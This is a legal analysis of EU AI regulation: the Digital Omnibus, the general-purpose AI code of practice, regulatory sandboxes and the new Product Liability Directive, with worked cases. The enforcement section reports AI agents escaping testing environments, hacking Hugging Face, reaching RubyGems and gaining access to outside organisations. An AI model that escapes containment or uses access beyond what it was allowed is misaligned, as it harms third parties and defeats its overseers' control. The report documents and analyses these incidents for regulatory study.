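The Digital Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which keeps some AI systems out of the high-risk category. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for convenience, user assistance, better performance or quality control unrelated to safety does not qualify. Software that plans the warehouse robot's route to save time would normally fall outside the definition, but if a fault in it could send the robot into a worker, the software is a safety component regardless of how the manufacturer describes it.

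The new definition has little effect on the skin-cancer software, which is itself the regulated product and so doesn't have to be a safety component to be high-risk. A different change helps some makers of connected equipment. An outside assessment no longer makes a product's AI high-risk if the product needs that assessment only because of risks that don't affect health and safety, such as radio interference.

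The Commission can also lift individual AI Act duties for Section A products where the sector law gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. This power covers the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 9 to 15 and most duties of providers and others in the supply chain. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt delegated acts that specify which AI systems benefit, which duties it is limiting and on what conditions. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three.

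For the skin software, the Commission might conclude that device law's risk management rules already cover what Article 9 requires, and limit that duty. It would be harder to show that device law matches Article 10, which requires the company to examine its training data for bias. In June, MedTech Europe called the mechanism "potential" and said the deal had not fully resolved its concerns. That seems fair, since a company cannot know which duties it can drop until the delegated acts appear.

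Joint standards would help companies that have to satisfy two laws. The Commission must ask the European standards organisations, "without undue delay", for standards that support a presumption of conformity with both the AI Act and the sector laws in Annex I. A maker of diagnostic software could then follow one document for its tests and records. But the organisations are supposed to base this work on harmonised standards already cited under each law. Most of the AI Act's standards are not finished, so the joint standards will probably arrive even later.

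The new text on joint standards is also relevant to the dispute about EN 18286. It refers to a presumption of conformity with Section 3 of the high-risk chapter as well as Section 2, and Section 3 contains Article 17 on quality management. This supports the view that a standard can give a presumption of conformity for quality management, although the legislators did not change Article 40(1), which grants the presumption.

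Some Section A laws, including the one on toys, let makers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards to all the relevant requirements. If the product contains high-risk AI, the maker must also have applied standards or common specifications covering every AI Act requirement in Section 2. No complete set exists yet, so if the duties applied today, a toymaker with a high-risk AI system would need a notified body to assess the product, even if it had followed every toy standard.

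The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets cybersecurity requirements for most connected devices and software sold in the EU. A high-risk AI system that meets that law's essential cybersecurity requirements counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as long as the declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act covers them. This rule was already in the Cyber Resilience Act, and the Digital Omnibus repeated it in the AI Act to make it easier to find. The rule covers only cybersecurity, so the maker still has to prove that the system is accurate and robust.

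This rule doesn't apply directly to the robot or the skin software. Medical devices fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act because device law has its own security requirements. The robot is now under Section B, where the AI Act's version of the rule doesn't apply, so its maker depends on how the Commission writes the machinery requirements. A connected toy with high-risk AI, or hiring software that employers install on their own computers, would be more likely to benefit from the rule.

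### Duplication and the risk of gaps

MedTech Europe argued that device law already sets rigorous requirements for safety and performance, so adding the AI Act "does not raise the bar". It said the added rules increase paperwork and may delay patients' access to new technology. It wanted a single route to compliance through device law, and made this case to the Commission's president with two other trade associations.

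The complaint is strongest on procedure. The single file, quality system and notified body remove much of the duplication in theory, but notified bodies still need a second designation, and companies still have to work out how two sets of definitions and duties fit together. The guidelines and delegated acts that would help them are not due until August 2027. A small device company would probably have to pay consultants to do much of that work now, and some of it may prove unnecessary.

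The AI Act does seem to add something of substance. According to its recitals, it deals with risks specific to AI, including bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, attacks by outsiders and lack of transparency, and complements the sector laws "without duplicating them". This is the legislators' own description and doesn't prove that any particular requirement is new, but the skin software shows how a gap could arise.

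Suppose the company trained the software mostly on photographs of light skin, and it misses more cancers on dark skin. If few patients in the clinical study had dark skin, the overall accuracy would still look excellent. Device law requires evidence that the product works for its intended patients, so a careful reviewer might ask for separate results by skin tone. Article 10 of the AI Act requires the company to look for such a bias in its data. If the company already does this for device law, it can put the same analysis in its single file with little extra work; otherwise, the AI Act adds a check that patients need.

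For this reason, comparing the laws one duty at a time seems better than moving a whole sector at once. The delegated acts on equivalent protection require this comparison, because the Commission has to identify an equivalent safeguard before it limits a duty. The interest groups' broader claims deserve some caution, because MedTech Europe's members would save money under a single regime and the companies that TÜV-Verband represents earn money from outside inspections.

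Moving a sector law to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I can work if that law has to take over the AI requirements, as machinery law does. Bias in machinery should remain covered, because the Commission must reflect the AI Act's data requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. Machinery inspectors also have good reason to look for bias, since a robot whose cameras detect some workers less reliably than others is a safety hazard.

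The list of AI Act provisions that the machinery rules must reflect omits some, including Articles 77 and 26. Article 77 lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, obtain a company's AI documentation through the market regulator. Article 26 sets duties for organisations that use high-risk AI, including a duty on employers to tell workers before using such a system in the workplace. A worker beside a robot would have had a right to that notice under Section A, but under Section B will have it only if employment law or some other rule provides it.

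## The EU code of practice and regulatory sandboxes

The AI Act's high-risk duties apply to finished systems, such as hiring software or a diagnostic device. A separate chapter sets duties for companies that build general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and underlie products such as ChatGPT. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but no harmonised standard supports them, because the Commission's request for AI standards deals with high-risk systems. Model companies use a code of practice instead, which protects them less than a harmonised standard would. The Act also provides for regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test new AI systems under an authority's supervision. Companies do not risk fines under the Act during this testing if they keep to the agreed terms.

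### Who wrote the code and what it asks for

Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones, to evaluate them, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These risks include help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

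Article 56 of the Act leaves the details of how to do this to codes of practice. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, helps to organise the codes. Thirteen independent experts drew up the code (The Star, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025), and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in the process (Hill, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The experts who led the work on safety had backgrounds in industry, academia and policymaking. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, they said the text was finished nine months after they were appointed.

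The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the third is only for those whose models pose systemic risk. A company that signs the safety chapter commits to writing a "Safety and Security Framework", which explains how it will identify and analyse systemic risks and decide whether they are acceptable. It must apply the framework to each model and normally give the AI Office a report on the model by its release. It must also let qualified outside evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for evaluators and found none.

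The chapter is more specific than the Act about the deadline for reporting incidents. The Act says only "without undue delay", but under the chapter a company has five days to send the AI Office a first report after learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

Commitment 8 deals with who inside the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider must assign responsibilities for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For example, a board committee might oversee risk, while the head of research owns the risks from training new models, a chief risk officer monitors them, and an internal auditor checks that the arrangement works. The provider must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

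A signatory to the code chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, as a company does under ISO/IEC 42001. But it has to show its framework and reasoning to a regulator that can demand changes, not just to an auditor that it pays.

### Who signed

The European Commission listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter does not apply to them for now. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

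xAI signed only the safety chapter. The European Commission's *General FAQ* warns that a company that opts out of a chapter loses the code's help in demonstrating compliance on that subject, so xAI has to show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

### What a signature is worth in law

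Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let a provider "rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means". The same provisions give a presumption of conformity to a provider that complies with a harmonised standard, but they contain no such presumption for codes.

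The European Union made this explicit in July 2026. Until then, Article 56(6) allowed the Commission to approve a code through an implementing act, a binding legal measure that would have given the code general validity across the Union. The Digital Omnibus removed that power. Its recital explains that codes "have limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so a formal act of approval is not strictly necessary. The Commission and the member states' AI Board still assess whether a code is adequate, and providers should be able to rely on one that passes. (The recital cites Article 54(2) for this, which concerns companies' representatives in the EU. It presumably means Article 55(2).)

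Suppose the AI Office suspects that a signatory did too little to find out whether its model could help with cyberattacks. If the company had met a harmonised standard covering the point, the Office would have to disprove compliance. The code gives the company an accepted way to make its case but does not shift the burden of proof to the Office. The company produces its framework, test results and model report, and the Office decides whether they satisfy Article 55.

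The gap is probably narrower in practice. The Commission has assessed the code as adequate, so it could hardly argue that a company that followed the code in full had broken the Act. The dispute would be about whether the company had followed it, and many of the code's measures leave room for argument because they call for "appropriate" steps.

The other advantages of signing depend mostly on the Commission's policy. In its invitation to sign, the Commission promised to focus enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the code. In its 2025 guidelines for model providers, it suggested that non-signatories compare their own measures with the code's and explain any gaps, and warned that they might receive more requests for information. Signing can also reduce a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to consider commitments under a code when setting the amount. Bertuzzi (2025),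 in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The Commission can still find that a signatory broke the law.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office would also treat signatories that did not carry out every commitment immediately as acting in good faith, and would not consider the code broken, according to the law firm Bristows. That year ended on 2 August 2026, when the Office gained its enforcement powers. It can now demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce risks and restrict or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). A company can also be fined for a misleading answer to a request for information (Cornelißen,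 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Office wanted to know how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. The requests come before any formal investigation (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026), and the Commission did not name the recipients.

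Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. Signatories are more likely to be in such a dialogue, so being left out may be a benefit of signing, but the Commission has not said that it chose providers on that basis. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers before the Office, interprets the requests to mean that the Office expects companies either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters "another way". If he is right, the Office is using the voluntary code as a benchmark even for companies that chose not to sign it.

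Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had signed the code. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office sent both companies requests after it judged the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient.

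OpenAI also failed to report an incident in May, when its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission has acknowledged receiving no report. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin, a researcher she interviewed, suggested checking whether companies keep their commitments in the code, which include reporting cyber incidents and reassessing risks after serious ones. A regulator can check a signed commitment more easily than a broad duty in a statute.

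It is less clear whether the Office could punish a company for what a model does before release. The Act generally exempts testing before a model goes on the market, but the Commission holds that the duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no consensus, because the Act is product legislation built around "placing on the market". The code can't settle this, because the Commission can fine a signatory only for breaking the Act, even if it has promised to manage risks throughout a model's life.

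The AI Office also has limited means to check what signatories tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the Office's safety unit has only about 40 people. The Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which could matter a good deal because most of the evidence of whether a company follows its own framework is inside the company.

### The case for codes and the case against

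The main argument for a code is that it can be written faster than a standard. The experts finished this one much faster than the standards bodies produced EN 18286. Even so, it appeared about two months after the Act's deadline and only three weeks before the duties began. A standards committee would almost certainly not have finished in time.

The code also drew on people who study advanced models, a small group that national standards bodies would have had trouble recruiting. Its chairs' names were public, and anyone can read the code for free.

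Critics can object that the companies helped write their own rules. Article 56 allows the AI Office to invite model providers to help draw up a code, and gives civil society, academics and others a supporting role. The providers also had a strong bargaining position, because a code that the largest of them refused to sign would have been of little use to the Commission, so the independent chairs had to write something that companies would accept.

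The larger problem may be how much discretion companies keep after signing the code. Each company writes its own framework and decides which risks are acceptable, and the Commission then focuses on whether the company keeps its commitments. A company could set lax criteria and follow them perfectly. The AI Office can object that such a framework doesn't meet the code or the Act, but it needs the staff and technical knowledge to argue with the company that built the model.

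The European Commission's October 2026 report on Commitment 8 interprets the commitment much as a court would interpret a statute, by examining its wording, context and purpose. It ends with a detailed checklist based partly on practice in other safety-critical industries. Such guidance leaves companies less room to choose an undemanding interpretation. It also makes the code more like regulation, although no legislature voted on the text and the Commission can no longer formally approve it.

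### Regulatory sandboxes

Britain's financial regulator opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016 to let new financial firms test products on a small scale under supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) traces the idea to clinical trials of medicines. Some financial regulators relaxed their rules for participants, but the AI Act's sandboxes do not. Their main purpose is to help companies work out how to comply before they start selling.

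Suppose the company that sells software for ranking job applicants wants to try a new version on real applications. It applies to a national authority, and the two agree on a plan for what the company will test, for how long and with what safeguards. The authority supervises the tests and advises the company on what the Act requires. The authority can stop the tests if it finds a serious risk that the company can't reduce.

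Article 57(12) protects the company from administrative fines for infringing the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection extends to other laws only if the authority responsible for them actively took part in the supervision and gave guidance. Without the data protection authority's involvement, the hiring company could still be fined for misusing applicants' data, so it would want that authority involved from the beginning. The Digital Omnibus makes that authority's involvement more likely by calling for data protection authorities to be associated with any sandbox that handles personal data.

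The protection seems narrow. It depends on the plan and the terms of participation, so it presumably does not cover what the company does after leaving. It also covers only fines, and the authority keeps its power to order corrections. Most importantly, under Article 57(12), participants remain liable for damage their experiments cause to others. If the software wrongly rejects an applicant during the test, she can bring any claim she could have brought without the sandbox.

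When the tests end, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did and the results. The company can also ask for written proof of the activities it completed successfully. Market authorities and notified bodies must take these documents "positively into account", with the aim of speeding up the conformity assessment, but the documents create no presumption of conformity. Ahern expects the lack of a presumption, worries about confidentiality and the lack of any relief from the rules to put companies off. A company that can get the presumption by following a harmonised standard may see little reason to spend months with a regulator. That argument is weaker while most of the AI Act's standards are missing, and a sandbox could be especially useful to a small company that has nobody else to ask.

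Sandboxes take a lot of an authority's time and help only the few companies that get in. Ahern also warns that national authorities may interpret the Act differently, which would encourage companies to apply wherever the advice is most lenient. In response, the EU's Digital Omnibus lets the Commission set common rules on how sandboxes are governed. The AI Office may also open an EU-level sandbox for certain systems it supervises, such as a chatbot whose maker also built the underlying model. Small and mid-sized companies get priority there, although probably few of them build both a model and a system based on it.

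The warehouse robot's maker can't use an AI Act sandbox yet. Machinery has moved to Section B of Annex I, so the sandbox rules apply to it only to the extent that the Commission has written the AI requirements into machinery law. The Commission has not done so.

### What each lets a company prove

| | Code of practice | Regulatory sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Providers of general-purpose models | Providers of AI systems whom an authority admits |
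| Evidence | The company's framework, model reports and records | An exit report and written proof from the authority |
| Who checks | The AI Office, mostly after release | The supervising authority, during the tests |
| Effect on compliance | An accepted way to show it, without a presumption | Authorities must give the documents favourable weight, without a presumption |
| Protection from fines | A possible reduction | No fines under the Act for following the plan and guidance in good faith |
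| Protection from injury claims | None | None |

A sandbox produces more independent evidence than the code of practice, because a public authority watches the tests and writes the report. But the report describes one version of a system over a limited period, and becomes less useful when the company retrains the software. The code's documents cover a model for as long as the company keeps them up to date. However, the company writes most of them, so their credibility depends on outside evaluations and the AI Office's checks.

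Either kind of document could be used as evidence in court. If the skin-cancer software missed a tumour during a sandbox trial, the company could show the judge that an authority had agreed to the plan, which would be some evidence that the company took care. The patient's lawyer could use the exit report against the company if the report recorded that the software performed poorly on dark skin and the company carried on regardless.

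## The new EU Product Liability Directive

The code of practice and the sandbox rules leave injury claims to other law. For defective products in the EU, that law is now *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a directive from 1985. It holds manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. If a manufacturer breaks a mandatory safety requirement, the court presumes that the product was defective, but following a safety standard creates no presumption that the product was safe.

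The Directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the 1985 directive covers only products sold before 9 December, so neither law would have covered a product first sold on that day. A correction published in May 2026 fixed the date, though the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products*, still gives the old one.

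Some older products will also come under the new rules. According to the recitals, a substantially modified product counts as a new product from the moment of the change, even if the change comes from a software update or an AI system's continued learning. A robot sold in 2025 could therefore fall under the new Directive after a major update in 2027.

### Which products and which injuries

The Directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device, in the cloud or as a subscription service. Lawyers had previously disagreed about this. The Directive also treats the provider of an AI system, as defined in the AI Act, as the system's manufacturer. English law generally does not treat stand-alone software as a product, according to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026).

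Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds it into a commercial product is still liable for the software's defects. Information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the content of an e-book. It is unclear whether they cover dangerous medical advice from a chatbot, which the claimant would call a software malfunction and the company would call information.

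Only individuals can claim, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, or the loss of private data. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses are not enough by themselves. The worker whose hand was crushed by the warehouse robot could claim under the Directive, but an applicant rejected by biased hiring software would have to rely on another law.

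The claimant can sue the manufacturer of the finished product and the manufacturer of a defective component, such as the company that supplied the robot's vision software. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. A contract cannot exclude or limit this liability. The new rules also remove the €500 excess for property damage and the cap on a manufacturer's total liability for personal injuries.

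Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that when a local company builds a medical chatbot on a foreign developer's model, the developer's responsibility remains unsettled. The Directive partly settles this for the EU. A model built into a product with the manufacturer's consent is a component, and its developer is liable if a defect in the model makes the product defective. But the developer of a free, open model might argue that it is not liable because it supplied the model outside any commercial activity.

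### When a product is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than "a person is entitled to expect" or than the law requires. For the first test, the court considers what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what the claimant hoped for or the company intended.

The court must consider all the circumstances. Those listed in Article 7 that are especially relevant to AI include how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, its ability to keep learning after sale, the effect of other products connected to it, and the needs of the people it is meant for. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A warning does not make a dangerous product safe. According to a recital, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

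The list also includes "relevant product safety requirements" and any recall. A recall counts as evidence of a defect but does not create a presumption of one, perhaps because that would discourage companies from recalling products.

The Directive's articles do not mention harmonised standards or certificates, but a court can consider them when deciding whether a product is defective. If a company's robot passed a demanding test of how it behaves around people, the result is useful evidence, though the court can still decide that the public was entitled to expect more than the test required. A management-system certificate carries less weight because it covers only the company's procedures.

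### Disclosure and the presumptions

The claimant initially bears the burden of proving that the product was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused the harm. With an AI system, most of the relevant evidence is in the manufacturer's files.

Under Article 9, once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order can cover only what is necessary and proportionate. It may require the defendant to compile or sort existing material into a new document, and the court can demand a version that is easy to understand. The defendant may have to disclose trade secrets, but the court can protect them by limiting who sees the documents or attends the hearing. The defendant can ask for evidence from the claimant in the same way.

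Article 10 then provides several presumptions. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of harm she suffered.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary or foreseeable use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes.

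If the claimant has established a defect and her injury is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused it.

A further presumption applies in technically difficult cases. If proving a defect, or its causal link to the harm, would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as one source of such difficulty, and say that the claimant need not explain how the AI system works or why that makes the case hard to prove.

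The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes two precedents for them in earlier rulings of the Court of Justice. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the Court allowed judges to treat a pacemaker as defective because its product group failed unusually often, without proof that the device itself was faulty. In *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), it allowed national courts to infer from serious, specific and consistent evidence that a vaccine was defective and that the defect caused harm, even without scientific consensus.

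Under the directive, a product that breaks safety requirements is presumed defective, but complying with them creates no presumption that the product is safe. There are good reasons for this: safety rules usually set a minimum, their authors cannot foresee every accident, and the manufacturer knows far more about the product than the person it injured. But the manufacturer carries the risk that a court will later expect more than any regulator or standards body asked for.

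A harmonised standard can still help a manufacturer indirectly. Suppose a claimant alleges that a robot breaches a legal requirement on accuracy, but the manufacturer followed an accuracy standard that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal. The manufacturer would argue that the law presumes that the robot meets the requirement, so the claimant has not shown a breach. The Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* that such a presumption did not bind a court deciding a contract claim. The argument seems stronger here because the question is whether the product met the requirement that the standard supports. Even if the argument succeeds, it only removes the presumption of defect, and the claimant can still prove the defect without that presumption.

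### The exemptions

Article 11 exempts a defendant from liability if it can prove certain facts. A manufacturer is exempt if it never put the product on the market, or if the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. The second exemption is of little use for most AI products, because it does not apply when the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps that control as long as it can send updates.

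A defendant also escapes liability if the defect is "due to compliance of the product with legal requirements". According to a recital, compliance must have been "precisely the reason" for the defect, so obeying the law is not a general defence.

For example, suppose a law required every household robot to cut power to its motors in an emergency, and a robot that did so dropped a pan of boiling water on someone. If the law allowed no safer design, the exemption would probably apply. It would not apply if the robot met every legal requirement but dropped the pan because of a programming error.

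Following a voluntary standard does not meet this test either. If the recommendation to cut the power came only from a standard, the manufacturer could have chosen another design, so the law did not require the defect. This holds even for a harmonised standard, which is part of EU law under *James Elliott* but remains voluntary, so the manufacturer may meet the law some other way. If a legislature made the standard compulsory, following it would meet the test, because the manufacturer would have had no choice.

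Another exemption covers defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so it is not enough for a company to show that it didn't know about the defect or that its industry doesn't usually test for it. If a standard describes a test for a hazard, it can even hurt the defendant, who will struggle to argue that the hazard was undiscoverable.

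The relevant period for this exemption includes the time when the manufacturer still controls the product. The explanatory memorandum to the German bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), concludes that a manufacturer with continuing control must follow scientific progress and correct defects that become discoverable later. A company that still controls its robot therefore cannot rely on the certificate from a single test and ignore later research.

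Article 3 stops member states from making the rules stricter or more lenient unless the Directive allows it. States may remove the exemption for undiscoverable defects in some cases, but they may not add new exemptions. A national parliament therefore could not reward companies for following AI standards by giving them a defence to these claims.

### A household robot in three versions

Suppose that in 2029 a company sells a household robot that carries dishes and laundry. Its AI vision system, which counts as high-risk, is designed to stop the arm when a person is close. By then the Commission has added the AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including one that the robot be able to keep logs. While a woman is kneeling on her kitchen floor, the robot swings its arm and breaks her wrist, and she sues the manufacturer.

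**Full conformity.** The company followed every relevant harmonised standard, had a notified body assess the robot, and discloses complete logs and test records. The logs show that the vision system mistook the woman for furniture. The company had tested the robot around standing and seated people, as the standard required, but never around anyone on the floor.

She cannot point to a broken safety requirement or a refusal to disclose. She might argue that the arm's swing was an obvious malfunction, but the company would reply that a missed detection is nothing like an exploding bottle. She still has a good case under the ordinary test, because people often kneel in kitchens and the public can reasonably expect a household robot to notice them. The company's certificates show that it was careful, but care is not a defence to her claim. The exemption for undiscoverable defects is unlikely to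 help the company, because a simple test would have revealed the problem.

Evidence of conformity is more useful when the facts are less clear. If the company had tested the robot around kneeling people thousands of times without a failure, the court might doubt her account of the accident or conclude that she had interfered with the sensors.

**Missing logs.** In this version, the robot has no means of recording what its vision system detected, although the law requires one. A recital states that this kind of breach should lead to a presumption of defect. Without the recital, the company could argue that the requirement was not meant to prevent this injury, because a recorder does not physically protect anyone.

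The company can try to rebut the presumption with its laboratory tests. But those tests covered other robots, and the company has no record of what this robot did in her kitchen.

Causation is harder for the claimant to prove. Article 10 presumes a causal link when the injury is typical of the defect, but broken bones are not a typical result of a missing recorder. The court might still presume the link if it treats the presumed defect as a fault in the robot's control of its arm. Otherwise, she can argue that the missing logs make her case excessively difficult to prove. If the court agrees, she needs to show only that a causal link is likely.

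The recital does not clearly cover a case where the robot recorded everything but the manufacturer later deleted the files. The robot was equipped to keep logs, and the company cannot disclose files it no longer has. The claimant would probably have to rely on the presumption for difficult cases or on national rules about destroyed evidence.

**Refusal to disclose.** Here the robot has a recorder. The woman shows the court her medical report, photographs of the kitchen and complaints from other owners. The court finds her claim plausible and orders the company to disclose its test records. The company refuses, citing trade secrets, so the court must presume that the robot was defective.

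Under the German bill, this presumption applies only after a company disobeys a court order, so ignoring a letter from the woman's lawyer would not trigger it. Once the presumption applies, the company will find it hard to rebut without the records it is withholding. A company with mediocre test results may therefore do better to disclose them and argue about what they mean.

### AI Act duties that do not yet apply

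The robot example is set in 2029 because most of the AI Act's high-risk duties start only in December 2027 or August 2028. According to a February 2026 article published by Chambers, a legal directory, a breach of the AI Act can raise the presumption of defect. This is probably right for duties that already apply, if they concern the product's safety. A gap in a company's quality management, the subject of EN 18286, is less likely to raise the presumption, because the test in Article 10 of the Directive is whether the product complied.

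Suppose the software that checks photographs for skin cancer goes on sale in 2027 and misses a tumour on dark skin. The patient then discovers that the company never examined the training data for bias. Article 10 of the AI Act will require this examination, but it won't apply to medical devices until August 2028. The patient could argue that the Act's requirements are already "laid down in Union or national law" because the Act is in force.

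That argument seems weak, because the presumption covers only mandatory requirements, and a duty is not mandatory until it applies. The legislators postponed the duties to give companies more time, and a presumption based on them would shorten that time. Medical device law already applies, however, so a breach of its safety requirements could raise the presumption.

The future duties can still serve as evidence in the case. The court must consider all the circumstances when it decides what safety people may expect, so a published law that describes a known danger of biased data is relevant. The patient could use it to show that specialists understood the problem and knew how to check for it. She would still have to prove the defect or rely on another presumption.

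The outcome is less clear if the company sells the software in 2027 and the injury occurs in 2029. If a product stays under the manufacturer's control, the court assesses its safety as of when that control ends. The German government explains in its bill that if the manufacturer still has control when the harm occurs, safety is assessed as of that time. It adds that a manufacturer able to send updates is expected to adapt the product to new safety requirements.

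But the AI Act generally lets companies keep selling an existing model without meeting its high-risk requirements until the design changes significantly. Because those requirements do not bind the model, the patient probably cannot use the presumption. The court can probably still take the newer requirements into account when it decides what safety to expect in 2029. No court has ruled on this, and the German explanation does not bind the Court of Justice.

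The same distinction applies to the code of practice for general-purpose models. A company that breaks a commitment in the code has not necessarily broken a mandatory requirement. To get the presumption, a claimant would have to show a breach of the Act itself and show that the breached duty concerned the safety of the product that hurt her.

### What certifiers owe the injured

If the robot's manufacturer goes bankrupt, the woman may want to sue the notified body that approved the robot. The Directive does not make notified bodies liable, so she would need a claim under national law.

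The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this kind of claim in its February 2017 judgment in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (Case C-219/15). According to the judgment, Schmitt received French-made breast implants in Germany in 2008. Two years later, the French authorities found that the manufacturer had used industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. She had the implants removed, but by then the manufacturer was insolvent. She sued TÜV Rheinland, the body the manufacturer had appointed to audit its quality system, for €40,000.

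Courts had already disagreed about TÜV Rheinland's liability. The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a commercial court in Toulon found it liable to French victims in 2013, regardless of whether the manufacturer had systematically deceived it. The German courts that heard such claims rejected them, until the Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court what the law required of a notified body.

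The Court of Justice held that a notified body's role under medical device law is to protect the people who use the devices. This did not automatically mean that the body had to compensate them, and the Court left that question to national courts (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*).

It also limited what a notified body has to do. A body that audits a quality system has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine the devices or check the manufacturer's business records (Irish Legal News, *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*; European Court of Justice, 2017). But if there is evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, the body must take the steps needed to do its job properly.

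An injured person therefore has to show that the notified body neglected one of its own duties and that national law lets her claim compensation. If the notified body saw a report that the household robot overlooked kneeling people and approved the robot anyway, she would have a reasonable argument in a country that allows such claims. Her claim would be much weaker if the manufacturer had hidden the report. The outcome also depends on the sector law, because *Schmitt* interpreted a medical device directive that the EU has since replaced.

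A private auditor that certifies a company under ISO/IEC 42001 is even harder to sue. The Court relied on the role EU law gives notified bodies, and the auditor of a voluntary standard has no such role.

### National laws

A directive takes effect mainly through national law, which member states had to have in place by 9 December 2026. Germany's parliament passed a new product liability act on 8 October and published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small software businesses (Januschewsky, 2026). In Austria, public consultation on the justice ministry's draft ended in November, but by 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament.

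An injured person generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company. If a country is late in implementing one, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. Someone injured by an AI app in Austria could therefore face the old argument about whether software is a product, at least until the new law passes. Januschewsky advises Austrian companies to act as if the new rules already applied, which seems sensible because the Directive leaves Austria little freedom to change them.

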